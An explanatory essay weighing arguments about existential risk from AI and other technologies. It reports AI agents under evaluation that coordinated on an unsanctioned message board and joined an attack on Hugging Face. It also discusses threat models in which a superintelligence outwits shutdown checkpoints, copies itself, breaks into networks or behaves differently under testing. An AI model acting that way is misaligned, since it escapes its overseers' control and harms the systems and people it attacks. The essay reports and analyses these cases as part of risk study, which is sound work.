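*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk. It argues that because some of the leading scientists in AI have raised the alarm, anyone who wants to set it aside must meet an "exceedingly high" standard, which includes a realistic estimate of the chance that they are wrong. This doesn't quite contradict Thorstad, who mainly asks what people should believe rather than what they can safely ignore, so a person could accept his figure of 1 in 600 and still think it too high to ignore.

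### Time to adapt

In his chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argues from how engineers and institutions normally behave. He takes nuclear war seriously but thinks the fear of runaway AI confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate. He defines intelligence as the ability to find means to an end, whatever that end is. He also finds the usual stories about runaway AI incoherent, because they require engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it, and a machine that can solve any problem but can't work out what its makers meant. Real engineers, he argues, test a system and fix its faults before they rely on it.

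He adds that warnings of doom can be harmful. In a 2013 survey of four English-speaking countries, most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should therefore focus on looking after themselves and those they love. But gloomy people may be more likely to believe the warnings, so the survey doesn't show that warnings cause fatalism.

His claim that intelligence doesn't dictate goals also supports the other side. If it is true, a very intelligent machine need not have good goals. It might understand what its makers meant and still have no inclination to do it. Testing would reveal this only if the machine behaved the same way during the test as it would afterwards.

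*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a more detailed case based on how slowly technologies spread. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products, which depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Factory owners, for example, got little benefit from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous tend to adopt technology even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will have time to notice problems and respond, and will decide how much power to give AI systems. They distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk and would rather make society better at absorbing harm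 than restrict who may have the technology.

AI has become much more capable since that essay appeared, most obviously at programming. This does not refute the essay, because better methods can still take decades to change the rest of the economy. But the companies that build AI can adopt their own systems without waiting for regulators or cautious customers, and they now use them for most of their programming and a growing share of their research. An accident could start at one of these companies long before the technology had spread elsewhere.

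In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Though small in scale, the incident counts against Pinker's confidence that engineers will keep a system contained while they test it. People could also investigate the failure and learn from it, which is how adaptation is meant to work. Jerry Kaplan, interviewed by Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, still considers the doomers mistaken after that summer's incidents with rogue agents.

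The slow spread of a technology is least reassuring when the risk is misuse. If a recipe for ruin exists, one person who finds it is enough to cause a catastrophe, however slowly hospitals and factories adopt AI.

### Chances to stop

Pinker's answer to anyone who imagines a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" is "don't build one". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind such remarks as an argument about checkpoints, which holds that superintelligence can threaten humanity only after a series of human decisions, and that people could stop at any of them. They could decline to build it. If they did build it, it would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, and they could refuse to automate the economy that far. They could also keep it away from weapons,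 or switch it off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested switching it off in 2016, but by 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would stop a superintelligence. By definition, it would plan and persuade better than people do. It could make money on the financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. These abilities are a good reason to expect it to outwit its guards, but a weaker reason to think it could do without the miners, power-station crews and chip makers it depended on. On that point, Swoboda and colleagues mostly assert that it would find a way.

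They consider the first checkpoint more promising, but it would work only if people recognised a dangerous system before they built it and then agreed to stop. AI models have repeatedly surprised their developers with new abilities. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, published a call for a six-month pause, and no leading laboratory joined it. The conclusion of the checkpoints argument is also weaker than it sounds, because it says only that people are able to prevent the catastrophe. To conclude that the catastrophe is unlikely, someone has to show that people are likely to prevent it, even when they are competing with each other.

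According to a related argument, from human frailty, AI could cause a catastrophe only if people designed it carelessly, used it recklessly or regulated it badly. Proponents conclude that because those failings are worth correcting anyway, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still create a danger together. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is itself a human frailty, but in that sense every technological disaster comes from frailty, and the advice to reduce it is too general to act on. Finding out which failings matter most would require studying the extreme scenarios. The argument does show that much of the work that would make extreme outcomes less likely is worth doing for ordinary reasons.

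### When to multiply

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps is sound if each figure is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. The result can be badly wrong if people estimate each step on its own.

Suppose five safeguards stand between a dangerous AI system and a catastrophe, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a reckless race between companies, and that each safeguard has an 80 percent chance of failing in a race and about a 2 percent chance otherwise. Each safeguard still has about a 10 percent chance of failing overall. But the chance that all five fail is now about 3 percent, more than 3,000 times higher than before, and nearly all of that risk comes from the race.

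The product also covers only one route to extinction, and ten independent routes with a 1 percent chance each combine to give a chance of almost 10 percent. Sceptics can reasonably reply that the routes may not be independent. If all ten require superintelligence, and the chance that anyone builds it this century is 3 percent, the total cannot exceed 3 percent, however many routes there are.

*Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that a risk assessment, however careful its calculations, only gives the probability of a disaster assuming its main argument is correct. Suppose a sceptic estimates the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and the true risk is 1 percent. The overall probability is then about 1 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

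Scientists normally ignore a scenario that depends on two or three hypotheses, each with at most a 1 percent chance of being true. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, which examines the safety case for an American particle collider, accepts that this is sensible in everyday research. But in judging whether an experiment could cause a global catastrophe, it treats even a one-in-a-million chance of error as "alarmingly high".

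### Marcus on extinction by 2030

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) replies that he has never seen a good explanation of how machines would kill every single person. He doesn't believe that machines are superintelligent yet or that they are trying to take over, but he argues that such an explanation would be needed even if they were and nobody could unplug them. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt but finds it unconvincing on this point. He also thinks such writers underrate human beings and know nothing about how war works.

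Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Marcus accepts that at least some people at these companies sincerely believe this, but he denies that technical skill makes people experts on how the rest of the world works. His concession about their sincerity is hard to reconcile with Ball's description, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, of AI extinction as a story that the industry itself has imposed.

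His argument is strongest against claims that a machine takeover is near. He presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually and rules out a takeover only for now and the near future, so someone could agree with him about 2030 and still worry about 2080. His demand for a detailed path is also open to Nielsen's objection that humans may be unable to describe what a superintelligence would do.

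Marcus writes that AI is already causing harm, and he considers the growing power of the leading AI companies highly dangerous in itself. He partly blames the doomers for that power, because he thinks investors put in billions more each time someone warns that AI will kill everyone. In 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause but not the one-sentence statement on extinction, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He told reporters that year that AI-generated disinformation could decide elections. He also said that people might use AI to cause mayhem in the markets, that Americans might wrongly blame Russia, and that the conflict could escalate into nuclear war. When asked about extinction, he said he didn't know, the Taipei Times (2023) reported.

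Thorstad's similar list includes fraud, faked photographs and videos, and armed drones that choose their own targets. He told Pierson and Gibert that he was "terrified" of what authoritarian governments might do with AI, and that people can share that fear without imagining a tyranny that lasts a million years.

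## The case against the concept itself

Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp believe that human extinction is possible and well worth studying, but think "existential risk" is a bad concept to study it with. Both were working in the field in 2021, she at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and he at a similar centre in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they call research on global catastrophes vital, but argue that the field's founders built their own idea of a good future into its central term.

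The standard definitions refer to humanity's potential, so anyone who applies them needs a view of what humanity could and should become. In Bostrom's 2013 paper the goal is technological maturity, roughly the greatest achievable economic productivity and control over nature. By that standard, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a nuclear war that killed everyone next year. Cremer and Kemp think few people would treat the two as equivalent. A defender can answer that the same category may include both bad and much worse outcomes, but maxipok, Bostrom's rule for setting priorities, doesn't distinguish between them.

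Ord's definition doesn't specify what humanity's "potential" is. He wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot tell which risks to reduce until they know what would count as losing their potential, which is what the discussion was meant to settle. They concede that this matters little for extinction, which almost everyone would want to avoid, but it matters more for dystopias, because people have to decide what makes a society dystopian before they can guard against one.

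Critics also argue that the definitions are too vague for scientific use. Bostrom's definition requires a "permanent and drastic" loss, but sets no threshold for how drastic the loss must be or how sure anyone must be that it is permanent. Two careful researchers who value different things could therefore disagree about whether the same danger qualifies.

### A narrow set of values

Cremer and Kemp call the field's early outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism with two ethical views, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, so adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermism is the view that, in at least some situations, people should choose whatever is best for the very long run.

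Few people hold all three views. In one survey, 23.6 percent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90 percent were men. Cremer and Kemp admit that an unpopular view may be correct, but they argue that it is risky to let one small group's values determine which dangers count when those dangers threaten everyone.

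The values also affect the advice. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that without technology the chance of avoiding existential risk would be "nil", since stagnation counts as one of the disasters. Someone who accepts this can support delaying a dangerous technology, but can hardly consider a permanent halt to progress safe. Cremer and Kemp think outright bans deserve more attention. They cite the 1976 convention against military weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. But it is harder for a company to give up a product it expects to be very profitable than for an army to give up weather modification.

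Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, also argues that the study of existential risk turns humanity's future into a technological optimisation problem. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, finds the same problem in books on AI safety, which tend to treat human interests as compatible enough for a machine to serve them all. Grba also traces much of the thinking about superintelligence to science fiction and the ambitions of the technology industry. Those origins may explain why the idea appeals to some people, but they don't show that it is false.

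### Emergency powers

If the threat is the end of humanity, almost any measure can seem proportionate. Governments have often used much smaller threats to escape legal limits. The Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without criminal prosecution. The danger of sudden nuclear war became the reason for letting the president alone order a nuclear attack. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead.

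Cremer and Kemp fear that existential risk could serve as a similar excuse. They point to Bostrom's proposals for surveillance and to his discussion, in his 2002 paper, of nanobots that could destroy the biosphere. If a state insisted on developing such a technology outside international control, he wrote, other states would have to treat the decision itself as an act of aggression, which could justify infringing its sovereignty. Cremer and Kemp think an aspiring autocrat could use these arguments, though they don't accuse Bostrom of wanting a tyranny.

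They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This suggests that emergency powers do harm, but governments may also use them more when a response is already going badly. Presidential control of nuclear weapons is decades older than the term "existential risk", so a different term would not remove the temptation. The history is a good reason to distrust drastic remedies, but it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

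### What Cremer and Kemp would put in its place

Some critics would divide the subject into four questions. Philosophers would ask how bad extinction would be and, separately, which kinds of society are worth protecting or avoiding. Scientists would study what causes global catastrophes and what could cause extinction, without waiting for the philosophers to agree. This would prevent at least one common mistake, since journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction, although it also covers collapse and dystopia.

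Cremer and Kemp also think we should ask how much climate change, or any other single hazard, adds to the overall chance of extinction, given how vulnerable societies are and how they are likely to respond, rather than whether it is an existential risk by itself. For example, spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet doesn't seem like a global catastrophe in itself, but if a nuclear war stopped the spraying for a long time, the planet would warm rapidly when the survivors were least able to cope. Someone who assessed the war and the spraying separately would miss this danger.

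Finally, they want citizens' assemblies and surveys to help decide which risks are worth taking, and a more varied group of researchers. They argue that diverse groups solve problems better and that democracies are good at preventing disasters such as famine. But an elected Congress passed the Patriot Act. Assemblies also seem better suited to deciding what risk people will accept than to estimating how large a risk is, which is the harder problem for AI and engineered pathogens.

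### How the concept changed

Some of what Cremer and Kemp wanted was already under way. Beard and Torres divide the research into three waves, placing themselves in the third, and describe how the meaning of "existential risk" changed from one to the next.

In the first wave, Bostrom sorted catastrophes by how they would keep humanity from a good posthuman future. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, and in "crunches" humans survive but can never become posthuman. In "shrieks" they achieve only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In "whimpers" a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value. Researchers mostly took one cause at a time and looked for ways to interrupt the chain of events from that cause to disaster.

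The second wave dropped the commitment to transhumanism but kept the aim of producing as much value as possible. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a world tyranny cuts the chance of a very good future from 80 percent to 20 percent, and any other future is worth nothing. Three-quarters of the expected value is gone, so the tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe even if it later falls and humanity recovers. Bostrom's definition, which requires a permanent loss, would exclude a tyranny followed by recovery. The new definition handles such cases better, but researchers can apply it only if they can estimate the probabilities and value of whole futures.

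Third-wave researchers have been less concerned with defining an ideal future, and many speak simply of extinction, the collapse of civilisation or global catastrophic risk. One of them, Karin Kuhlemann, complains that researchers prefer "sexy" risks to "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion and freshwater scarcity. The sexy risks are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline. She also distinguishes the harm of going extinct, which living people would suffer, from the loss of value in being extinct. For someone who cares mainly about the first, a disaster that kills most people is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone, which is close to the opposite of Parfit's view.

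The waves overlap, and many researchers have moved between them without feeling they had changed their minds. The third wave's looser vocabulary lets people with different values work together but makes their estimates harder to compare. Evidence that soil erosion is likely to do great harm also doesn't establish that it could end humanity.

### From "if" to "then"

Another objection concerns how people reason about technologies that do not yet exist. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) observed that ethical arguments about nanotechnology and human enhancement often began with an "if" about a future invention, then demanded action now as if the invention were already possible. For example, it is fair to say that if ageing could be stopped, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Without that condition, the argument becomes that anyone who doubts today's research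 on ageing is already complicit in murder.

Nordmann describes several ways in which the "if" disappears. One is to extend a trend. In 2002 paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and four years later they could send 40. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, at this rate of improvement patients might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. Another way is to reverse the burden of proof. His example is Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that assuming human-level AI was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann thought this treated a lack of certainty as evidence.

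He contrasts this with global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He notes that nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water. He thinks ethical concern is limited, and that philosophers who devote it to incredible futures neglect technologies already in use. His example is deep-brain stimulation, which can relieve tremors and depression at the flick of a switch but raises hard questions about dependence and control.

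The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the worry about speculation is a distraction. If ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, science would have to proceed without ethical guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics would be impossible. She thinks people should focus on whatever will do the most good, whether or not it is a current problem. An unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough. This answers the claim that speculative ethics is always wasteful, but people must still judge which speculations are worth the effort. Grunwald takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about future technology if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he would not call it applied ethics.

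Nordmann's warning applies to any argument that begins by supposing a superintelligence and ends with an urgent demand. But an argument that estimates how likely superintelligence is, and keeps that estimate in its conclusion, still treats it as uncertain, though the estimate may be poor. His choice of AI as an example is also less convincing now, since machines do much of the intellectual work that seemed remote in 2007. He considers a vision of the future a reasonable subject of debate if it underlies research that people are funding now, and superintelligence meets that test because companies are openly spending money on building it.

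### Does extinction crowd out other harms?

Critics now often apply Nordmann's point about scarce concern to AI, arguing that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who saw different portrayals of AI's risks. According to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities, concern about current problems stayed high even after people saw dramatic warnings. In all conditions, people worried more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about a catastrophe.

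*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A survey respondent can worry about every risk at once, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. The experiments did not measure laws, grants, newspaper space or researchers' choice of careers, nor what years of warnings might do. Testing those effects would require following budgets and bills over time and estimating what would have happened without the warnings.

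Donors divert some money intentionally. Bostrom contrasted efficient philanthropy with "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and an effective altruist who gives to AI safety has usually chosen not to give that money to something else. Cremer and Kemp counted about $196 million in grants that Open Philanthropy alone had made for potential risks from AI by the end of 2021, though not all of it concerned existential risk. Calling this a distraction assumes that the money would have done more good elsewhere, which is the point in dispute.

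Warnings of extinction may be a poor way to win the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

Benthall worries that warnings about extinction also divert attention from public health. He finds it odd that they cause so much more alarm about AI, because if the feared catastrophe is an engineered virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and someone might eventually make it without AI. He is right that better defences against disease would help in either case. But if AI brings the virus forward by ten years, there are ten fewer years to build those defences.

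### A plainer definition

Defining an existential catastrophe as the death of all, or nearly all, humans avoids most of the trouble with "potential". A utilitarian and someone who cares only about people now alive can both want to prevent that, for different reasons. Cremer and Kemp themselves suggest that some scholars may prefer to study only extinction. This definition would also include a case in which machines killed everyone and went on to build a flourishing civilisation. Bostrom's might not, because it concerns intelligent life that began on Earth, not only humans.

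"Nearly all" still needs a number. If it means 99 percent, about 80 million people could survive, and the definition would put Parfit's two nuclear wars in the same class. Any threshold is arbitrary, but researchers who disagree about ethics can apply it in the same way. They would also need new estimates, since nobody can work out the chance of such an event from Ord's 1 in 6. They would need another name for a permanent tyranny, which might kill hardly anyone but which many people would consider as important to prevent.

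The other objections remain. A government could claim emergency powers to prevent extinction however anyone defined it, and probably more easily if the definition was simple. A careless writer could still omit the "if", and money spent on preventing extinction still couldn't be spent on anything else.

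## The case for calling it speculative but serious

Someone who doubts that technology poses an existential risk, and accepts most of the complaints about weak evidence, can still think the hypothesis deserves investigation and some precaution. There is little direct evidence about existential catastrophes, so nobody should put much trust in a precise probability. But ignorance doesn't justify a probability near zero either, and the possible loss is extreme.

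Distrust of precise numbers spread in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people had just discovered that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction, and that some put them at 10 or 20 percent or far higher. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that most people treat such a figure as an expert estimate when it comes from a senior researcher, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. He is right that the numbers sound better founded than they are, though the same objection applies to a very low number.

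### Agnosticism about existential risk

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026) calls his general position "X-Risk Agnosticism" (x-risk is short for existential risk). He doesn't know which way of estimating the risk is best. One way is to reason from humanity's record of never having wiped itself out. Another starts from the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, which might mean that intelligent species tend to die out before spreading across the galaxy. People can also defer to the specialists on each danger, or judge the arguments for themselves. Some of these methods give a very low risk and others a disturbingly high one. Chappell can't confidently reject any of them, so he gives each some weight.

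Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to a gloomy view on which the risk of catastrophe this century is 10 percent, and the rest to a view on which it is practically zero. Their overall estimate of the risk is then 1 percent. To bring it down to one in a million, they would have to be 99.999 percent sure that the gloomy view was wrong. This is why Chappell thinks complacency takes extreme confidence. He suggests that society should spend something on reducing the risk unless people can put it below roughly one in a million. By comparison, he trusts that a given nuclear reactor has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing catastrophically in his lifetime, but if he lived near one, he would still want it to have safety engineers.

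Chappell leans towards a risk of about 1 percent this century and considers anything from 0.1 to 5 percent reasonable, though he admits the numbers are basically made up. Thorstad's rough figure of 1 in 600 falls inside that range, and Ord's 1 in 6 is well above it. Chappell can imagine an argument that would lower his own figure to 0.1 percent. He finds it much harder to imagine one that would show there was nothing to worry about, because it would have to refute every pessimistic view.

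The arithmetic depends heavily on how much weight the gloomy views deserve. A sceptic can reply that nobody has given a good reason for the 10 percent figure, and that being unable to refute a view is a poor reason to believe it even slightly. Several gloomy views might also share an assumption, such as that intelligence brings power, in which case they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Chappell's argument about AI, subtitled *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, assumes less. He holds that there is at least a 1 percent chance that superintelligence will arrive within five years, and that people cannot be confident humanity would long survive its arrival. He adds that slower progress could also gradually take power away from humans. He thinks a 1 percent chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is already a "credible near-term risk",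 which people should investigate urgently and guard against. The 1 percent is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance of extinction. If superintelligence had a 1 percent chance of arriving and then a 5 percent chance of ending humanity, the combined chance would be 1 in 2,000.

One reader of *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* objected that current language models lack abilities that general intelligence would need, such as learning to plan, so their progress is no evidence that general intelligence is near. That objection has become harder to defend now that AI has solved mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for decades. Even someone who expects today's methods to fail can dismiss the risk only if they are more than 99 percent sure that no other method will succeed in time.

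### How a newcomer arrived at it

Gowers, who is not a specialist, came to a similar position. In the summer of 2026 Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. When he asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of his new institute, Gowers decided he should think harder about the subject. Until then his "anxiety of choice" had been climate change.

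He admits that part of him had been avoiding the question. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. A person who avoids a subject because it might demand too much of them learns nothing about whether the danger is real.

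Gowers describes the debate as a series of layers. At the bottom are the arguments that occur to people when they first consider the question. Above them are the usual replies, then the replies to those. His own main argument in January 2025 belonged to the bottom layer. He argued that an AI would have to want to kill everyone, and that it wasn't clear AI could want anything. The usual reply is that a machine can pursue a goal without feelings or desires, just as a chess program can work towards checkmate without wanting to win. A sceptic can answer that a program with a goal during one game need not have a lasting goal that conflicts with people's interests. The debate then turns to how AI agents behave when they work for long periods, which researchers can study.

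Gowers compares people who stop at the bottom layer to climate deniers who repeat points that scientists answered long ago. The comparison is only partly fair to AI sceptics, because climate scientists can reply with a long record of measurements, while many of the replies to AI sceptics are further arguments. Gowers doesn't say that the top layer favours either side. He hopes to persuade readers that their first objections have answers, and considers himself far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk.

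He does think the stakes are high enough to justify the work. In his account of Tsimerman's argument, mathematicians who reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That is correct if the probability falls by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. If it falls by 0.1 percent of its starting value, from 1 percent to 0.999 percent, the figure is about 80,000. Nobody knows whether mathematicians can achieve either reduction.

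### Risk without a single number

Nielsen believes the risk from superintelligence is large enough to take very seriously, but he refuses to give a "probability of doom". He calls the concept badly misleading because the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. Some choices would make disaster almost inevitable within decades, and others would make it extremely unlikely. The term began to frustrate him when he heard people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own decisions couldn't change the outcome. He thinks it serves mainly as marketing, since a high or low figure from a respected person makes others stop and wonder why. He is also wary of pessimism, because people who don't know of a solution easily conclude that none exists.

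A probability can take choices into account. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if companies race to build superintelligence and 1 percent if governments agree to slow them down, and she puts the chance of a race at 75 percent. Her overall figure is about 8 percent. A colleague might also say 8 percent because he thinks the danger is the same whatever governments do. Their "probability of doom" is identical, but she has a strong reason to work for an agreement and he has none. Nielsen's objection is a good one against using the single figure to decide what to do. It is weaker against using the figure as a forecast, since a passenger can sensibly estimate the chance that a bus will crash even though the driver's choices affect it.

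### Why not prepare for an alien invasion?

The agnostic argument could justify too much. If someone gives 1 percent credence to a view on which hostile aliens have a 1 percent chance of arriving this century, the risk is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times Chappell's suggested threshold. Few people would conclude that governments should build defences against them. *Will AI end everything?*, a talk on how to guess about the danger, answers the complaint that AI risk is abstract by comparing it to the Second World War as seen from 1935, which was abstract only because it hadn't happened yet. But an invasion from Mars hadn't happened yet either, so anyone who takes one unrealised danger seriously and ignores another needs some way to tell them apart.

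A speculative risk is easier to take seriously when its mechanism is known. An alien invasion may be physically possible, but nobody has found any aliens, so nobody can say how they would travel or what they would do. Biologists already know how viruses infect, spread and kill, although it is uncertain whether an engineered one could reach everybody. AI falls somewhere between the two. Benthall objects that the hazard is too vague and finds the harm vague as well, asking which outcomes are supposed to be "similarly" bad to human extinction.

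It also matters whether the world is moving towards the capability that the danger requires. No measurement shows aliens getting closer, but for human technology Nielsen compares three dates. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026 biotechnology had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller groups, far more cheaply. These are judgments about three moments, not measurements, and it is doubtful that even the arsenals of 1960 could have caused extinction.

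The trend in AI is easier to document. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that within a year Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. This shows that AI progress need not stop at human ability. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so success there is limited evidence about running a company or fighting a war.

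Concern among informed people is another reason to pay attention to the risk, particularly when they have no commercial interest in AI. Benthall notes that the latest warnings came as AI companies were about to offer their shares to the public. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the danger. Green (2026) argues in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that nobody can attribute mathematicians' alarm to company hype, because they can see for themselves how fast AI is developing. Terence Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the AI industry.

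The letter is good evidence about the speed of progress, which the signatories have watched in their own field, but much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, since mathematicians have no special knowledge of that question. Marcus similarly considers Coxon a good witness to what people inside the companies believe, but not an expert on everything Coxon warns about.

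Finally, research has to be able to make progress. The fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere was speculative, but physicists could test it by calculation, and in 1946 they concluded that even a thermonuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Eight years later, the designers of the Bikini bomb underestimated its yield because they wrongly assumed that one of its two forms of lithium would be inert. Good physicists can still make mistakes, but a calculation that others can check is far better than dismissing the question.

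Researchers can study some questions about AI in a similar way. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a model of biological sequences, on about 128,000 genomes but left out viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants or fungi. The model performed very badly when prompted to produce viruses that infect humans. Nielsen expects that further training on such viruses would quickly undo the protection, and the developers warned that additional training might get round it. Researchers can examine safeguards like this without knowing the probability of extinction. Astronomers can also look for signals from other civilisations, but nobody can test a defence against an unknown technology.

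Mechanisms, trends and informed concern help people judge how likely a danger is, while tractable questions show whether work on it would achieve anything. A danger can lack all of these and still be real, as the atomic bomb was before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. An undiscovered recipe for ruin could be another such danger today. This is a reason to keep some research broad, but not to treat every imaginable disaster alike.

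### A hidden estimate, or none at all

People who expect extinction hear "speculative" as a polite word for "unlikely". Bensinger and colleagues write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Anyone who believes that will find research and some precaution far too weak a response. Moderate language can also conceal an alarming opinion. Bensinger and colleagues quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has said he would tell governments there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but on another occasion said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50 percent.

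Sceptics suspect that agnostics start from ignorance and arrive at a 1 percent risk without justifying the figure. Chappell asks the sceptics to be equally open about their own estimates. When other philosophers confidently dismiss the risk from AI, he often can't tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't.

Any decision about money implies something about the probability, but usually only an upper or lower limit. Suppose a programme would cost a dollar for each person alive and remove a tenth of the risk, and a life is worth $1 million. The programme is worth its price if the risk is above 1 in 100,000. A supporter needs to believe only that the risk exceeds this threshold, and doesn't have to decide whether it is 0.1 or 5 percent. The assumption that the programme would remove a tenth of the risk may be harder to defend than the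 probability.

This reasoning favours cheap research, especially research that could change people's estimates, but it is less helpful for judging expensive measures. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* asks whether governments should halt progress or divert public effort over risks that nobody can quantify accurately. For such measures, the difference between a 0.1 percent and a 5 percent risk could decide the matter. Chappell rejects only the extremes. He thinks 0.001 percent of the world's resources, roughly $1 billion a year, would be too little and 99.9 percent would be far too much.

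The Royal Society's Fellows asked their president to declare an AI "emergency". A conference followed, but Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubts that this was what they had in mind. Someone who considers the danger speculative but serious could defend either declaring an emergency or holding a conference.

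## What humanity's survival so far shows

Humanity's survival so far is much better evidence about natural dangers, which people have always faced, than about new technology. Many people nonetheless feel that it ought to count against the hypothesis that technology poses an existential risk.

### A limit on natural extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the natural risk from the age of the species, because surviving that long meant surviving every natural danger, known or unknown. Listing every hazard and adding up the chances could miss something nobody has discovered.

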